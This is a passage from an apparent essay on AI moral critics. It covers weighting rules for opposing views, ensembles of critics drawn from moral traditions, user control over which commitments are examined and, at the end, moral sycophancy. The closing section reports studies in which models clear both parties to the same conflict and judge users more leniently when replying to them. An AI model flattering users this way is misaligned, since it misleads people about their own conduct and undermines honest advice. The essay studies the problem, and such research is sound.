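| Equal approval | 5 | 5 | 50% |

Depending on the weighting rule, the same user could end up almost certain that execution is wrong or fairly confident that it is permissible, without hearing a bad argument. Real users would probably change their views much less, but the direction of the change would still depend on the rule.

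The critiques differ in content as well as in the number of points for each side. With only two points, the critic for execution might argue that murderers deserve to die and that executions protect the public, but leave out what the state owes victims' families. Equal time and equal approval both produce a 5-to-5 split, but under equal time the developer picks the points, whereas under equal approval supporters of execution can reject an answer that makes their case badly.

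The table also shows that giving a position 60% of the space isn't the same as telling people that it has 60% support. The user who hears six points for and four against ends at 80% because each point doubles the odds. If each point raised the odds by only a quarter, she would end at 61%, which is close to the public's 60% only by coincidence. With the same split over twenty points, she would end at 71%, or at 94% if each point doubled the odds. So even a developer who knew exactly how confident people ought to be couldn't get them there just by dividing the space in that proportion.

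### When the minority is right

Weighting moral positions by how many people hold them is most dangerous when the majority is wrong. Suppose 2% of people in a slave-owning society oppose slavery. If a critic makes ten points per conversation and divides them in proportion to each view's support, the abolitionists get a fifth of a point. In practice, the critic either leaves out their view or gives it one point in every five conversations, alongside 49 points for the other side.

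Replacing the public with specialists might not help. Aristotle defended slavery, so a panel of ancient philosophers would have been a poor guide. An AI trained on that society's writing would probably reproduce most of its assumptions, and might well treat it as settled that slavery is acceptable.

The damage could also be hard to undo. Abolitionists had to persuade people who disagreed with them. If most people get their moral criticism from a system that gives little space to unpopular views, those views will reach few people and stay unpopular, and the next survey will then seem to confirm the weights.

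Stray and colleagues point out that equal approval treats small groups better, because a small side's approval counts as much as a large side's. But the group first has to count as a side. They acknowledge that this is a hard problem and suggest a method that chooses a fixed number of positions to represent a population. With $k$ positions, it guarantees representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least $1/k$ of the population. Abolitionists who made up 2% of the population would be guaranteed representation only if the developer allowed at least fifty positions. Stray and colleagues also acknowledge that the method represents people, not ideas, so a view is included because enough people hold it, not because it is plausible. The survey might also leave out the people with the most reason to object to slavery, since a slave-owning society would be unlikely to ask the people it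 enslaved.

One reply is to guarantee minority views a minimum share, such as two points out of ten. This would have helped the abolitionists a lot. But there are many minority views, and five of them at two points each would fill the whole conversation. A minimum share based on numbers would also treat abolitionists at 2% in a slave-owning society the same as defenders of slavery at 2% today. To give the minimum to only one of these groups, someone has to judge the views themselves, which is what weighting by agreement was supposed to avoid.

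A lenient version of the epistemic criterion may be the best compromise. The developer could give the minimum share to any view that doesn't depend on clearly false factual claims and whose supporters have some answer to the standard objections. If there are too many such views to fit in one conversation, the critic could rotate them. Some bad views would get through, and users would waste time on them. But wrongly excluding a correct view seems worse, because it could help a serious moral mistake last for generations. The developer would still have to judge what counts as an answer to an objection, but that is easier than deciding which side is right.

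### Separating space from support

Another reply is that a single number shouldn't determine both how much space a view gets and how well supported it is said to be. The space can depend on how much users would learn from hearing the view, and the display can state separately how well supported it is. The user in the death penalty example could hear five points on each side and then read that 75% of the philosophers surveyed leaned against capital punishment and 18% leaned in favour. Likewise, the abolitionists could get a full hearing even if the display reported that hardly anyone agreed with them.

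This seems better than any of the five rules alone, but it works less well than it should because people don't fully correct for what they see, as Koehler found with the economists' comments. The statement could also influence people too much, since someone who reads that only 2% of people oppose slavery may stop considering the arguments.

The developer also has to choose whose support to report. If 60% of the public favours the death penalty and 75% of philosophers reject it, the two figures would probably push the user in opposite directions. Reporting both would be fairer, and would show the user that people who study the question for a living tend to disagree with the public, so she can ask why. The developer should not present either figure as a measure of how good the arguments are.

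### The developer's influence returns

Opposing critics were supposed to stop the developer from steering users through the choice of objections. A weighting rule gives some of that influence back, because the developer can no longer leave a side out but can still affect how much weight it gets. Under equal time, the developer chooses the list of positions. Under public opinion, the developer chooses the population, and a survey of a country without the death penalty might find far less support for it than a survey of Texas. Weights based on specialist opinion depend on who counts as a specialist, and weights based on the AI's judgement depend on how the developer trained it. Even equal approval requires someone to decide what the question is and who the sides are. For gun control, Stray and colleagues considered several existing survey questions before settling on their own wording.

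The influence is smaller if the developer adopts one rule for every question before seeing what it implies. Someone who wants to push users towards a particular view on abortion then has to accept the rule's effects on every other question. Publishing the weights would help outsiders check that the developer had followed the rule. But a developer can often guess the effects in advance. In American politics, permitting abortion and opposing the death penalty are both liberal positions, and the philosophers surveyed favoured both by large margins. A developer who preferred liberal answers could choose the specialist rule for that reason and then apply it consistently.

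AI companies have already published rules on balance. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the February 2025 version, OpenAI said that its models should help users make their own decisions, which includes "avoiding steering users with an agenda". thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists two rules from that version that bear on contested questions: "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". The closest recent change on settled questions is in the August 18, 2026 update, which clarifies how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

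Under the constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should give balanced information where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly. This is close to Hand's approach and raises the same question of who decides which moral disagreements are reasonable.

OpenAI seems aware of the problem. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if OpenAI's models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI therefore has its models follow a chain of command that includes users' and developers' instructions. But a model still has to give a default answer when a user asks about the death penalty without further instructions, and a default that reaches so many people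 also has broad influence.

A developer can share that influence by asking the public about the rules. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes OpenAI's survey of over 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI made some changes where they didn't. The survey gave outsiders a say, although OpenAI still decided which changes to adopt. A developer could run a similar survey on weighting rules, asking people to choose one before they learn which side it would favour on the questions they care about most.

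OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all published work on testing their models for political bias. Stray and colleagues complain that the methods are opaque, that the tests cover only the American divide between liberals and conservatives, and that none of them uses human ratings of the answers. A model could pass such a test and still be badly unbalanced on a question that doesn't divide people along party lines, such as what the woman in the earlier example owes her brother.

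Developers who build on a model can also override good defaults. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to follow user and developer instructions except in specific categories, such as requests for help with violence. thezvi lists the two rules on perspectives among the user-level rules, which instructions can override. A company that sells a moral critic could therefore tell the model to raise objections to only one side, and its customers might never see the instruction.

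## Critics drawn from different moral traditions

An ensemble of tradition-based critics gives the user several grounds for objection, even if the critics agree on the answer, whereas opposing critics argue two sides of one question. In the house example, a Kantian critic could remind the woman that she told her mother she would see to it. A Confucian critic could ask what she owes a brother who nursed their mother, and a utilitarian critic could point out that he rents while she already owns a flat. All three objections favor giving up the house, but it still matters which one persuades her. If she gives it up because of the promise, she will probably take other promises more seriously, whereas acting on her brother's need may lead her to wonder about people who need it more than he does.

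An ensemble can also raise points that a pair of opposing critics would leave out. Neither had a reason to mention the widow who rents the ground floor, but a utilitarian critic should bring her up because it has to count everyone affected.

These benefits hold only if the critics are independent of each other, each represents its tradition faithfully, and the choice of critics doesn't decide the result in advance.

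### A library of mentors

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, propose a system of separate AI "mentors", each representing one tradition. A user might talk to virtual versions of Epictetus, Confucius and some modern thinkers, who might also talk to each other. One tradition could have several rival mentors. Volkman and Gabriels compare each mentor to a book that never ends and the whole system to a library. The user helps write the conversation and has the final say over it. Developers could build the system one module at a time, and Volkman and Gabriels count earlier proposals for a Stoic AI and an AI based on John Rawls's principles of justice as modules.

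They prefer this to a single neutral machine because they think any single assistant faces a dilemma. If it only helps users apply their existing values more consistently, it can't do much for someone whose values are bad. If it promotes particular values, users who don't share them have to either obey it or stay as they are.

Lara's SocrAI tries to avoid the dilemma by asking neutral questions. Volkman and Gabriels see this as progress but object that the real Socrates was a philosopher with views of his own, not a "neutral librarian". They also quote Rosalind Hursthouse, who argued that a moral theory is bound to be inadequate if any clever adolescent can apply it without judging what is truly worthwhile. An assistant that checks only for clarity, logic and factual support seems to have the same weakness.

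They also object that moral progress has come from people with different convictions challenging each other. They compare this to science, where researchers favour their own hypotheses and rely on colleagues to expose their biases. One neutral machine would leave out the disagreement that exposes bias.

This is a good argument for having more than one critic, but it gives little guidance on which ones to include. A Stoic and a utilitarian have no equivalent of the experiments that can often settle a dispute between two biased scientists. Volkman and Gabriels say that the system as a whole comes close to the neutrality of a marketplace of ideas, or of an excellent librarian. But someone still has to choose the critics, just as a librarian has to choose which books to buy.

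They also consider the worry that so many competing perspectives would confuse the user and make moral improvement harder. They accept that this might happen, but reply that a philosopher's proper role is to make things harder. People gain practical wisdom by working through questions themselves and lose it when a machine does this for them. A conversation may even end in *aporia* (Greek for being at a loss).

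This answers someone who wants moral questions to be easy, but it doesn't remove the risk of steering the user. A bewildered user might side with whichever mentor already agrees with her, or with the one who spoke last. Volkman and Gabriels would judge the system by how clearly, cogently, profoundly and sensitively the user takes part in moral discussion, as a teacher judges a philosophy student. They call it "an empirical matter" whether mentors built on a model like GPT-3 would help users do this, and they didn't test it.

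### Two panels and 32 ventilators

In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) built a working ensemble, ADEPT (AI Deliberative Ethics Protocol Toolkit), in which OpenAI's o3 model played all six members of a panel. Zohny gave each persona a written profile with its main principle, the questions it would typically ask, its decision criteria and the kinds of argument it should avoid.

The panel had to advise a group of English hospitals that expected 58 patients to need a ventilator within 72 hours and had only 32 ventilators. It could choose one of four rules:

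1. Give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, reassess them every 48 hours, and move a ventilator to someone else if a patient gets much worse.
2. Rank patients by their chance of survival and settle ties for the last ventilator with a lottery. People from the most deprived areas and front-line health staff get an extra ticket.
3. Allocate each ventilator once, and never take it from a patient in order to give it to another.
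4. Follow rule 1, but give essential workers extra points.

The members made opening statements, replied to each other and voted by secret ballot. Zohny then replaced two of the six members and ran the debate again. The votes were:

| Panel member | First debate | Second debate |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Rule 2 | Rule 2 |
| Intensive-care nurse | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
| Consequentialist | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
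| Virtue ethicist | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
| Catholic bioethicist | Rule 2 | not on the panel |
| Care ethicist | Rule 2 | not on the panel |
| Deontologist | not on the panel | Rule 3 |
| Legal adviser | not on the panel | Rule 2 |

Rule 2 won by four votes to two both times, but only the disability-rights advocate supported it in both debates. (Zohny's abstract says that all four continuing members changed their positions, but his vote records show that three did.)

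The arguments changed too. In the first debate, the Catholic bioethicist objected that moving a ventilator would make one patient's death a means of helping another, and the care ethicist worried about trust between families and staff. In the second, the legal adviser said that no English authority supported taking a ventilator away solely to give it to someone else. The deontologist rejected rule 2 as well, because giving out extra lottery tickets failed to show everyone equal respect.

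The members who stayed found new reasons for their new votes. The consequentialist first estimated that rule 1 would save six to nine more people than rules that never allowed a ventilator to be moved. In the second debate, it decided that lost public trust, lawsuits and staff departures outweighed the extra survivors. The virtue ethicist had praised rule 2 for its "neighbourly concern", but now argued that hospitals make a covenant with each patient they put on a ventilator, and that only rule 3 guaranteed they would keep it.

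The same rule won after the members changed, but the reasons for it were different. The second debate focused on legal and duty-based reasons, with much less about religion or caring relationships, which could affect how a reader judges the next case.

### Are the critics independent?

Agreement among several critics is strong evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. Critics can lose their independence by talking to each other.

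*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. Each model rated how acceptable it would be to break a moral rule for a greater benefit, both alone and in groups of two or three copies of itself. The groups had six rounds to discuss the case and work towards a shared judgement. In personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, the groups rated the harm as more acceptable than the models did alone. The odds of a higher rating rose by about 80% across all the models, although GPT-4.1's shift was clear only in groups of three. The groups showed no significant shift on impersonal dilemmas, such as the switch case.

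All the members of each group were copies of one model, so the shift must have come from the discussion itself, not from a utilitarian member persuading the others. But Keshmirian and colleagues told the copies to seek agreement and didn't assign them moral traditions. A Kantian critic instructed to defend its position might not shift, and Keshmirian and colleagues suggest adding dissenting voices as a remedy. If the Kantian critic did shift with the rest, the ensemble would lose its main objection to sacrificing people just when the user needed to hear it.

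Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss with each other who was to blame in 1,000 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. In one format, two models answered at the same time, then read each other's reasons and answered again. GPT changed its verdict in at most 3% of cases, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41%.

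When the models took turns instead, GPT agreed with Claude much more often if it answered second. The two models agreed in the first round in almost 90% of cases when Claude went first, compared with 66% when they answered at the same time. When GPT went first, they agreed in only 40%, so reading GPT's answer seems to have made Claude more likely to disagree. The models had been instructed not to change their verdicts just to reach consensus.

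Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once and note that newer models had already replaced the ones they tested. The exact rates may not carry over, but the order effects are large enough to justify having every critic write its objections before reading the others', as a simple precaution. Volkman and Gabriels' mentors could still talk to each other afterwards, as long as the user could see what each had said first.

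Critics that never read each other's objections can still share a bias if one model plays them all. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) created 500 personas that varied in age, gender, country, social class, politics and personality. They had four models play these personas and judge who was more to blame in 131 relationship conflicts. Human raters had averaged a neutral 3 on a five-point scale. But with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, every group of personas blamed the narrator more than the other people involved. Only Qwen3-235B didn't follow this pattern.

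GPT-4o leaned the same way without any persona, averaging 2.86. The personas changed how much each group blamed the narrator, but not which side the group leaned towards. These are averages, and individual personas disagreed often enough for Liu and colleagues to set up debates between them. Still, someone who polled the personas could easily mistake the model's own lean for agreement among people of every age and nationality. The experts who tested CONSIDER had warned of this kind of apparent diversity.

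### Does a Kantian critic argue like a Kantian?

Even an independent critic is of little use if it misrepresents its tradition. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) partly tested whether models do this by checking whether they contradicted themselves. They asked three small open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) about four situations. For each situation, they worded three questions to hint at deontology, three at utilitarianism and three at virtue ethics. They then translated the answers into formal logic and looked for conflicts between answers to questions that hinted at the same tradition.

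On average, 25% of the pairs of answers conflicted for deontology and 22% for utilitarianism. The maximum of 78% in the abstract comes from a situation in which someone lies to their dying mother, who has dementia and keeps asking for her dead husband. Seven of the nine pairs of answers to the deontological questions about this situation conflicted.

These figures probably overstate how incoherent the models were. Nokhiz and colleagues stated in one question about the mother that lying violated a universal duty to tell the truth, and in another that telling the truth would put a rigid rule above the duty to protect her. A model that simply went along with these leading questions would contradict itself. They also counted some answers as conflicting that many readers would find compatible, such as one that the right choice depends on motivations and consequences and another that it depends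 on weighing honesty against harm.

A critic can also be consistent without being faithful to its tradition, since it could misread Kant the same way every time. In one answer, Llama said the lie could be a justifiable act of compassion, even though the question appealed to a universal duty of truthfulness. Kant would have rejected that answer, but nobody had told Llama to respond as a Kantian. This suggests that developers need to spell out what a critic stands for, as Zohny did in his profiles.

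Zohny's personas still had problems. The consequentialist persona changed its vote, which was compatible with its theory, since a consequentialist can change her mind after noticing that a policy would damage public trust. But the persona gave no data for the numbers behind either vote, and Zohny describes its new reasoning as "adaptively convenient". The care ethicist persona cited specific studies for its claims about distress and public trust, but Zohny found that the attributions were wrong. A user who trusted the persona's expertise might not have checked them.

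Training a model on a thinker's works may produce a closer likeness than giving it a written profile. Volkman and Gabriels mention a project that trained GPT-3 on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's works, and experts on Dennett often mistook its output for his. But a model can sound like a philosopher without objecting to the things he would object to. A better test would be to show people from a tradition some of the critic's objections and some of the views it accepted, and ask whether they would have responded the same way.

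A critic can also find faults that aren't there. In 2025, Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues had six models answer questions and then review their own answers as ethical, legal or psychological evaluators (*Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning*). The tasks were about social bias and factual accuracy, not moral views. The clearest failure came from the psychological evaluator, which had instructions to be sceptical and look for cognitive biases. With Gemma 3 27B in this role, accuracy rose by 6 points on the factual questions but fell by 6 points on the bias questions. On the bias questions, it changed 126 right answers to wrong ones, 122 of them to "cannot be determined".

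On the bias questions, the ethical evaluator raised Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy by nearly 3 points and lowered Gemma 3 27B's by almost 1. So theory-guided critique doesn't always overcorrect, but a critic told to look for one kind of fault may report it even when the answer is fine.

Tradition-based critics could have the same problem as assigned opponents. If a developer asks a model for a Stoic objection to every view, the model will produce one even for views no Stoic would mind. The user then learns nothing from the fact that the Stoic critic objected. Each critic should therefore be free to say that its tradition has no objection.

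### Does the membership decide the result?

The same rule won both ADEPT debates despite the change of members, but this was partly luck. In the first debate, the four members who took part in both split two against two, and the Catholic bioethicist and the care ethicist gave rule 2 its majority. If two people who favoured moving ventilators had replaced them and nobody else had voted differently, rule 1 would have won by the same margin.

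Zohny concludes that the choice of perspectives can materially change the outcome. This is plausible, but he ran each panel only once, with a setting that lets o3's answers vary between runs, so some of the three changed votes could be due to chance. He also suggests that rule 2 may have won both times because o3 itself tends to favour solutions that seem fair or uncontroversial. Running each panel fifty times, and repeating the test with other models, would help to separate these explanations.

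Liu and colleagues tested personas rather than moral traditions, but their results suggest that some kinds of diversity matter more than others. Politics and personality most affected how personas assigned blame. Libertarian-left personas blamed the narrator least and authoritarian-right ones most, while social class had no significant effect. A panel whose members differed only in class would therefore add little, even though it would look varied.

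Membership also affected whether the personas agreed. Liu and colleagues paired personas that initially disagreed and let them debate for up to five rounds. Libertarian personas reached agreement more often and faster than authoritarian ones. A developer who wanted consensus from a panel could therefore get some of it by choosing members who give way easily.

### When are five objections one?

Suppose a man wants to stop seeing his father, who has never hit him but belittles him at every visit. Five critics, all running on the same model, object to his view that he may cut off contact:

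- **Kantian:** He owes gratitude to the person who raised him, and his father's rudeness doesn't cancel that debt.
- **Utilitarian:** His father is old and alone, and would lose more than the son would gain.
- **Confucian:** A son should correct a parent gently and not abandon him.
- **Stoic:** His father's remarks can't harm him unless he lets them. (Epictetus did argue that nature entitles people to a father, not to a good father.)
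- **Buddhist:** His resentment will stay with him after the visits stop.

How much should it worry him that all five object? Suppose each critic is free to raise no objection, and objects to 80% of mistaken views and 40% of sound ones. One objection then doubles the odds that his view is mistaken. If he starts at even odds and the critics are independent, five objections bring the odds to $2^5 = 32$ to 1.

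Now let $c$ be the chance that the critics aren't independent at all, because the model has a general lean on such questions and all five merely express it in different vocabularies. The odds that he is mistaken become

$$\frac{0.8\,c + 0.8^5\,(1-c)}{0.4\,c + 0.4^5\,(1-c)}$$

| Chance that all five express one lean | Odds that he is mistaken | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 10% | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
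| 50% | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 100% | 2 to 1 | 67% |

Even a 10% chance that the critics share a lean removes most of the evidential value of their agreement. Five independent critics would all object to a sound view about 1% of the time, compared with 40% for five critics who share a lean.

The critics could realistically share a lean in this case. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that GPT-4.1 appealed more often to personal boundaries and autonomy, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet appealed more to constructive dialogue and reconciliation. Five critics running on Claude might all tell the man to talk to his father, and five running on GPT might all defend his right to stay away. Using several models would help only to the extent that their leans differ.

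The calculation covers only what he can infer from the critics' agreement. He can also weigh their reasons, and then it matters less where the reasons came from. His father's loneliness and his debt of gratitude are two separate considerations even if the same model produced both.

But objections that sound different may depend on the same premise. The Kantian, the utilitarian and the Stoic all assume that the visits don't do the son serious harm. If years of belittling have made him depressed, gratitude may no longer require him to visit, he may have more to gain from staying away than his father has to lose, and he may be unable to follow the Stoic's advice. The son could check which fact or value each objection depends on. If he has good reason to reject one premise and all three objections fail without it, they should count as roughly one objection.

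*CogniAlign* (Abrar, 2025) describes a system in which four AI agents argue about moral questions from the standpoints of neuroscience, psychology, sociology and evolutionary biology, and an arbiter combines their arguments. In Abrar's tests, the system outscored GPT-4o on the breadth and depth of its explanations across more than sixty questions. But all four agents judge actions by whether they help individuals and groups to survive. Abrar admits that this standard could justify putting someone through great pain to extend their life by a few weeks. If the agents all approved such treatment, they would offer four kinds of evidence that it prolongs life but no independent support for the idea that survival is what matters.

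### Side by side or merged?

An ensemble can show its objections side by side or merge them into one answer. Merging saves time and avoids repeating the same point in different terms, but it adds a rule for what to keep, which the user can't see. For example, Li-Chen and colleagues built an ethical evaluator that combines eight approaches in one critic, including duties, consequences, virtues and care. A user who received its revised answer wouldn't know which approach had prompted the revision, or whether another had opposed it.

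A vote count can also leave out objections to the winning option. ADEPT's disability-rights advocate voted for rule 2 as the least damaging option, but argued that the survival scores would underrate many disabled patients because researchers had validated them on people without disabilities. Zohny says this claim needs checking. If true, it is a serious objection to the winning rule, but the four-to-two tally shows only the advocate's vote in favour. ADEPT keeps the full transcript, so a careful reader could still find the objection.

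Merging verdicts after a discussion can make a hard question look settled. When all three of Sachdeva and van Nuenen's models took turns, they reached agreement on virtually every conflict, even though the researchers had chosen the conflicts that most divided human commenters. A user who saw only the agreed verdicts would see near-unanimity on questions that people find difficult, which is the reverse of false balance.

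Showing the objections side by side avoids this, but the user may then treat five columns as five votes. A better display would group only the objections that share a premise, name the traditions behind each group, and list any tradition that had no objection. The man would then see that three of the objections assumed the visits were harmless, and he could consider that assumption once.

### Who chooses the traditions?

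In most designs, the developer chooses the critics. Zohny acknowledges that his choice of personas framed the debate and limited what it could cover. He suggests that a later version could detect gaps and propose new members, such as a civil-liberties advocate when a debate has become too utilitarian. This might work for familiar gaps, but a model that has learned little about a tradition is unlikely to detect that the tradition is missing.

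The available texts also favour some traditions. A developer can base a critic on Kant or Epictetus because their words survive in books, with centuries of commentary. A mostly oral tradition provides much less text, and a critic based on it may repeat what outsiders wrote.

Giving each tradition one critic has the same weakness as equal time, because the result depends on how the developer divides the traditions. Utilitarians and other consequentialists could share a critic or have one each. If rival schools each get a mentor, as Volkman and Gabriels allow, a tradition with many schools could supply most of the mentors.

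Giving each tradition one seat on the panel would create false balance if users took it to mean that Stoicism is as well supported or as widely followed as every other tradition there, rather than only that Stoics have noticed something worth considering. In the vaccine experiments, outnumbering the deniers made no clear difference, which gives some hope that people don't simply count seats. But those panels had two obvious sides, and users may behave differently when five traditions seem to be on the same side.

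Giving traditions equal seats can also favour strict views, because critics only object. With the error rates in the example about the father, 92% of sound views would draw an objection from at least one of five independent critics. Adding a sixth tradition would raise this to 95%. A user who amended her view after every objection would follow the prohibitions of every tradition on the panel, which no single tradition requires. Developers could reduce this pressure by also asking each critic for the best defence its tradition could give of the user's view.

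Developers could reasonably choose critics from traditions that start from different premises, rather than from the most famous traditions. They could then rerun the ensemble without each critic in turn and see which objections disappear. A Stoic critic whose removal changes nothing could be replaced with one from another tradition. If every mention of what children owe their parents disappears with the Confucian critic, users should know that this point depends on one critic.

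## User control over which commitments are examined

Letting users decide what a critic examines would take that decision away from the developer. But a user could control at least four different things:

- the topic, such as the death penalty or what she owes her brother
- the commitments open to challenge, so that she can exempt some of them
- the critics or traditions she hears
- the force of the challenge, from a gentle question to the strongest available objection

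CONSIDER lets its users choose the topic and correct the summary of their position, but an AI agent chooses the opponent. The four kinds of control overlap, so a user who can't exempt her commitment to family from examination can protect it almost as well by hearing only Confucian critics or by asking for objections gentle enough to dismiss.

Exemptions need the most care because they put more pressure on the commitments still open to criticism. In the flood example, the user couldn't keep strict versions of all three of her commitments, to strangers, family and honesty. If she exempts family, the critic's objections can only push her towards doing less for strangers or telling a lie. In the earlier example, where she started 80% confident in each commitment, one objection to each open commitment would leave her 60% confident in her commitments to strangers and honesty, and still 80% confident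 in her commitment to family. A critic that a developer had biased in favour of family would have the same effect, except that here the user chose the bias herself.

### The argument from autonomy

The case for letting her choose has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A person has special authority over the moral commitments she lives by.
2. No conversation can examine all of them, so someone has to choose.
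3. If the developer or the critic chooses, it can steer her without her noticing.
4. If she chooses, any change that follows is her own doing.
5. So she should choose.

Queloz's (2025) argument in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* supports premise 1. If Paris is west of Prague, then everyone should believe that it is, but Queloz argues that truths about what to do are less systematic than truths about geography, which leaves more for each person to settle for herself. Savulescu and Maslen, whom Volkman and Gabriels quote, claim that an AI tailored to a user's values would even increase her autonomy by helping her overcome her psychological limitations.

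Premise 1 is most plausible for commitments that mainly affect the user's own life. It is less plausible for her views about how to treat other people, because those views affect them too.

Premise 4 is weaker. She can only choose among commitments she has noticed or the system has listed. She also chooses before hearing the objections, so she doesn't know what she is ruling out. She may be most tempted to exempt the views she would find hardest to defend.

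Choosing which commitments to examine may help users practise moral skills, though. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, warn that people who defer to a machine's moral advice could lose moral skills through disuse. Noticing which of one's own views need testing is plausibly one of those skills, but a user who exempts the same commitments every time gets little practice at it.

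A developer can decline to let a user exempt a commitment from criticism without violating her autonomy, provided she knows beforehand what the critic will examine. She can already escape criticism by closing the app. An exemption would give her something more, a critic that keeps testing her other views while leaving this one alone.

### More consistent, but better?

Volkman and Gabriels pose a dilemma for single assistants that applies directly to user control. An assistant that serves the values a user already holds preserves pluralism but does little to improve the user morally, while one that promotes other values may lead to what they call exhaustive enhancement, where moral improvement consists of doing as the machine says. Letting users exempt some values from examination leaves even less room for improvement, because the critic can no longer test all of a user's values even for consistency.

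Michał Klincewicz, whose 2016 paper Volkman and Gabriels discuss, objected that users might start with the wrong values and become more consistently wrong. He proposed that the AI have substantive moral commitments and try to persuade users of them, but leave decisions to the users.

Volkman and Gabriels think his objection is important but easy to overstate, because many people fall short of their own idea of morality and clearer thinking can help them. Clearer thinking fails only for people who aren't on any path to improvement, and they suspect that anyone who assumes this about users will end up wanting users to obey the machine. But this reply works only if the clearer thinking extends to the user's bad values. If she has exempted those values from examination, the critic can only make her other views consistent with them.

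### Which version of the user decides?

A user may want an exemption today that she would have refused last month. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls the general version of this difficulty the Anchoring Problem. It concerns personalised advisers, which help people live by their own values instead of a creed built into the adviser. Lang's adviser keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to be, and it gives advice meant to narrow the gap between them.

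Suppose a user has said that she wants to be a strict vegetarian. A generous host offers her a meat dish, the adviser reminds her of her goal, and she answers that it isn't really hers. The adviser may have misunderstood her, she may have changed her mind, or she may be making an excuse. An adviser that sticks to the values she set out with ("drops anchor") will miss real changes, while one that accepts whatever she says now ("chases the horizon") will go along with every excuse.

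Lang's solution is co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user both have to give reasons. The adviser can demand more explanation for a change that is abrupt, significant and poorly motivated than for a small one. The user has to justify her claim that her values have changed, but not the new values themselves. If the evidence is unclear, the adviser leaves its models as they are and waits.

Lang recognises that a person's official values aren't always her best ones. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes it is wrong to do so. An adviser that relied on Huck's stated beliefs might have treated his decency as weakness of will.

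Waiting also favours the user's old values, which the adviser remembers better than she does. In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, Queloz (2025) imagines an adviser telling a user that she felt differently on 132 previous occasions, and thinks she may find this hard to resist even if the adviser is wrong. Lang replies in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025) that so much evidence should be hard to resist, as it would be if thirty friends and relatives said the same. Lang's reply is reasonable if the question is what she used to value, but every genuine change of mind looks like an outlier at first, so the record alone can't show that she hasn't changed.

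A moral critic can avoid most of this problem because it can raise an objection without knowing who the user really wants to be. It could let her add or remove an exemption at any time, ask her why, and accept the change even if her reason is poor.

Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, argues that AI moral advisers should be generalist rather than personalised because practical deliberation is personal. Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, calls this conclusion counterintuitive. One reason to accept it is that personalisation could narrow a user's moral development, since an adviser fitted to her existing values is unlikely to introduce her to values she has never considered. In Live Science, Leuenberger also raises the concern that people who rely on AI for questions such as which political candidate they like may forget how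 to answer them without it.

Lang expects many personalised advisers to encourage their users to seek out other people and ideas. For instance, an adviser is unlikely to tell someone who wants to be a more attentive father to see less of his family. Lang accepts that a user who aspires to radical self-reliance could become more insular, but he blames the aspiration for this. That possibility is a reason not to let users of a moral critic choose every tradition they hear from. Listening to an occasional critic from outside their selection would take a few minutes and might raise something they didn't know they were missing.

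### When a model sides with whoever is asking

Suppose the woman who inherited her mother's house describes the dispute with her brother to a model, and he gives the same model his own account. If it tells her she has done nothing wrong by keeping the house, and tells him he has done nothing wrong by demanding it, it is probably flattering at least one of them.

Researchers use a test called ELEPHANT to measure "moral sycophancy", which a model shows when it clears both parties to the same conflict. The test pairs posts from a Reddit forum whose readers decided the poster wasn't at fault with versions that tell the same story from the other party's side. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave 1,000 pairs to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, testing each model through both its API, which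 developers build on, and its consumer interface. DeepSeek cleared both parties in 82% of pairs through the API and 43% through the consumer interface.

DeepSeek's result ran against the general pattern. Across this measure and three others, such as softening criticism, flattery was usually more common through the consumer interfaces, with odds up to 7.6 times as high. A developer who tests a model through one route therefore can't assume that users of another will get the same criticism.

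A model that clears both parties isn't always flattering them. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. A sensible reader might think neither did anything terrible, but the models could only answer "at fault" or "not at fault". But such cases can't explain all of DeepSeek's 82%, because the figure was much lower for the same pairs through the other interface.

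Other work suggests that models judge people more leniently when talking to them. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), seven models judged the same actions independently and in a reply to the user. When the two judgements differed, the model had most often blamed the user independently but cleared them in the reply. *SyPS* (2026) adds that tests with neutral wording may understate the problem, because real users often express distress, confidence or a wish for validation.

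Avoiding training on users' preferences may not be enough to prevent flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked the small open model SmolLM3 3B through its training. Among replies to posters the forum had judged at fault, the share that validated the poster rose from 5% to 62% when the model learned from example conversations. After the next stage, preference training, it was 52%.

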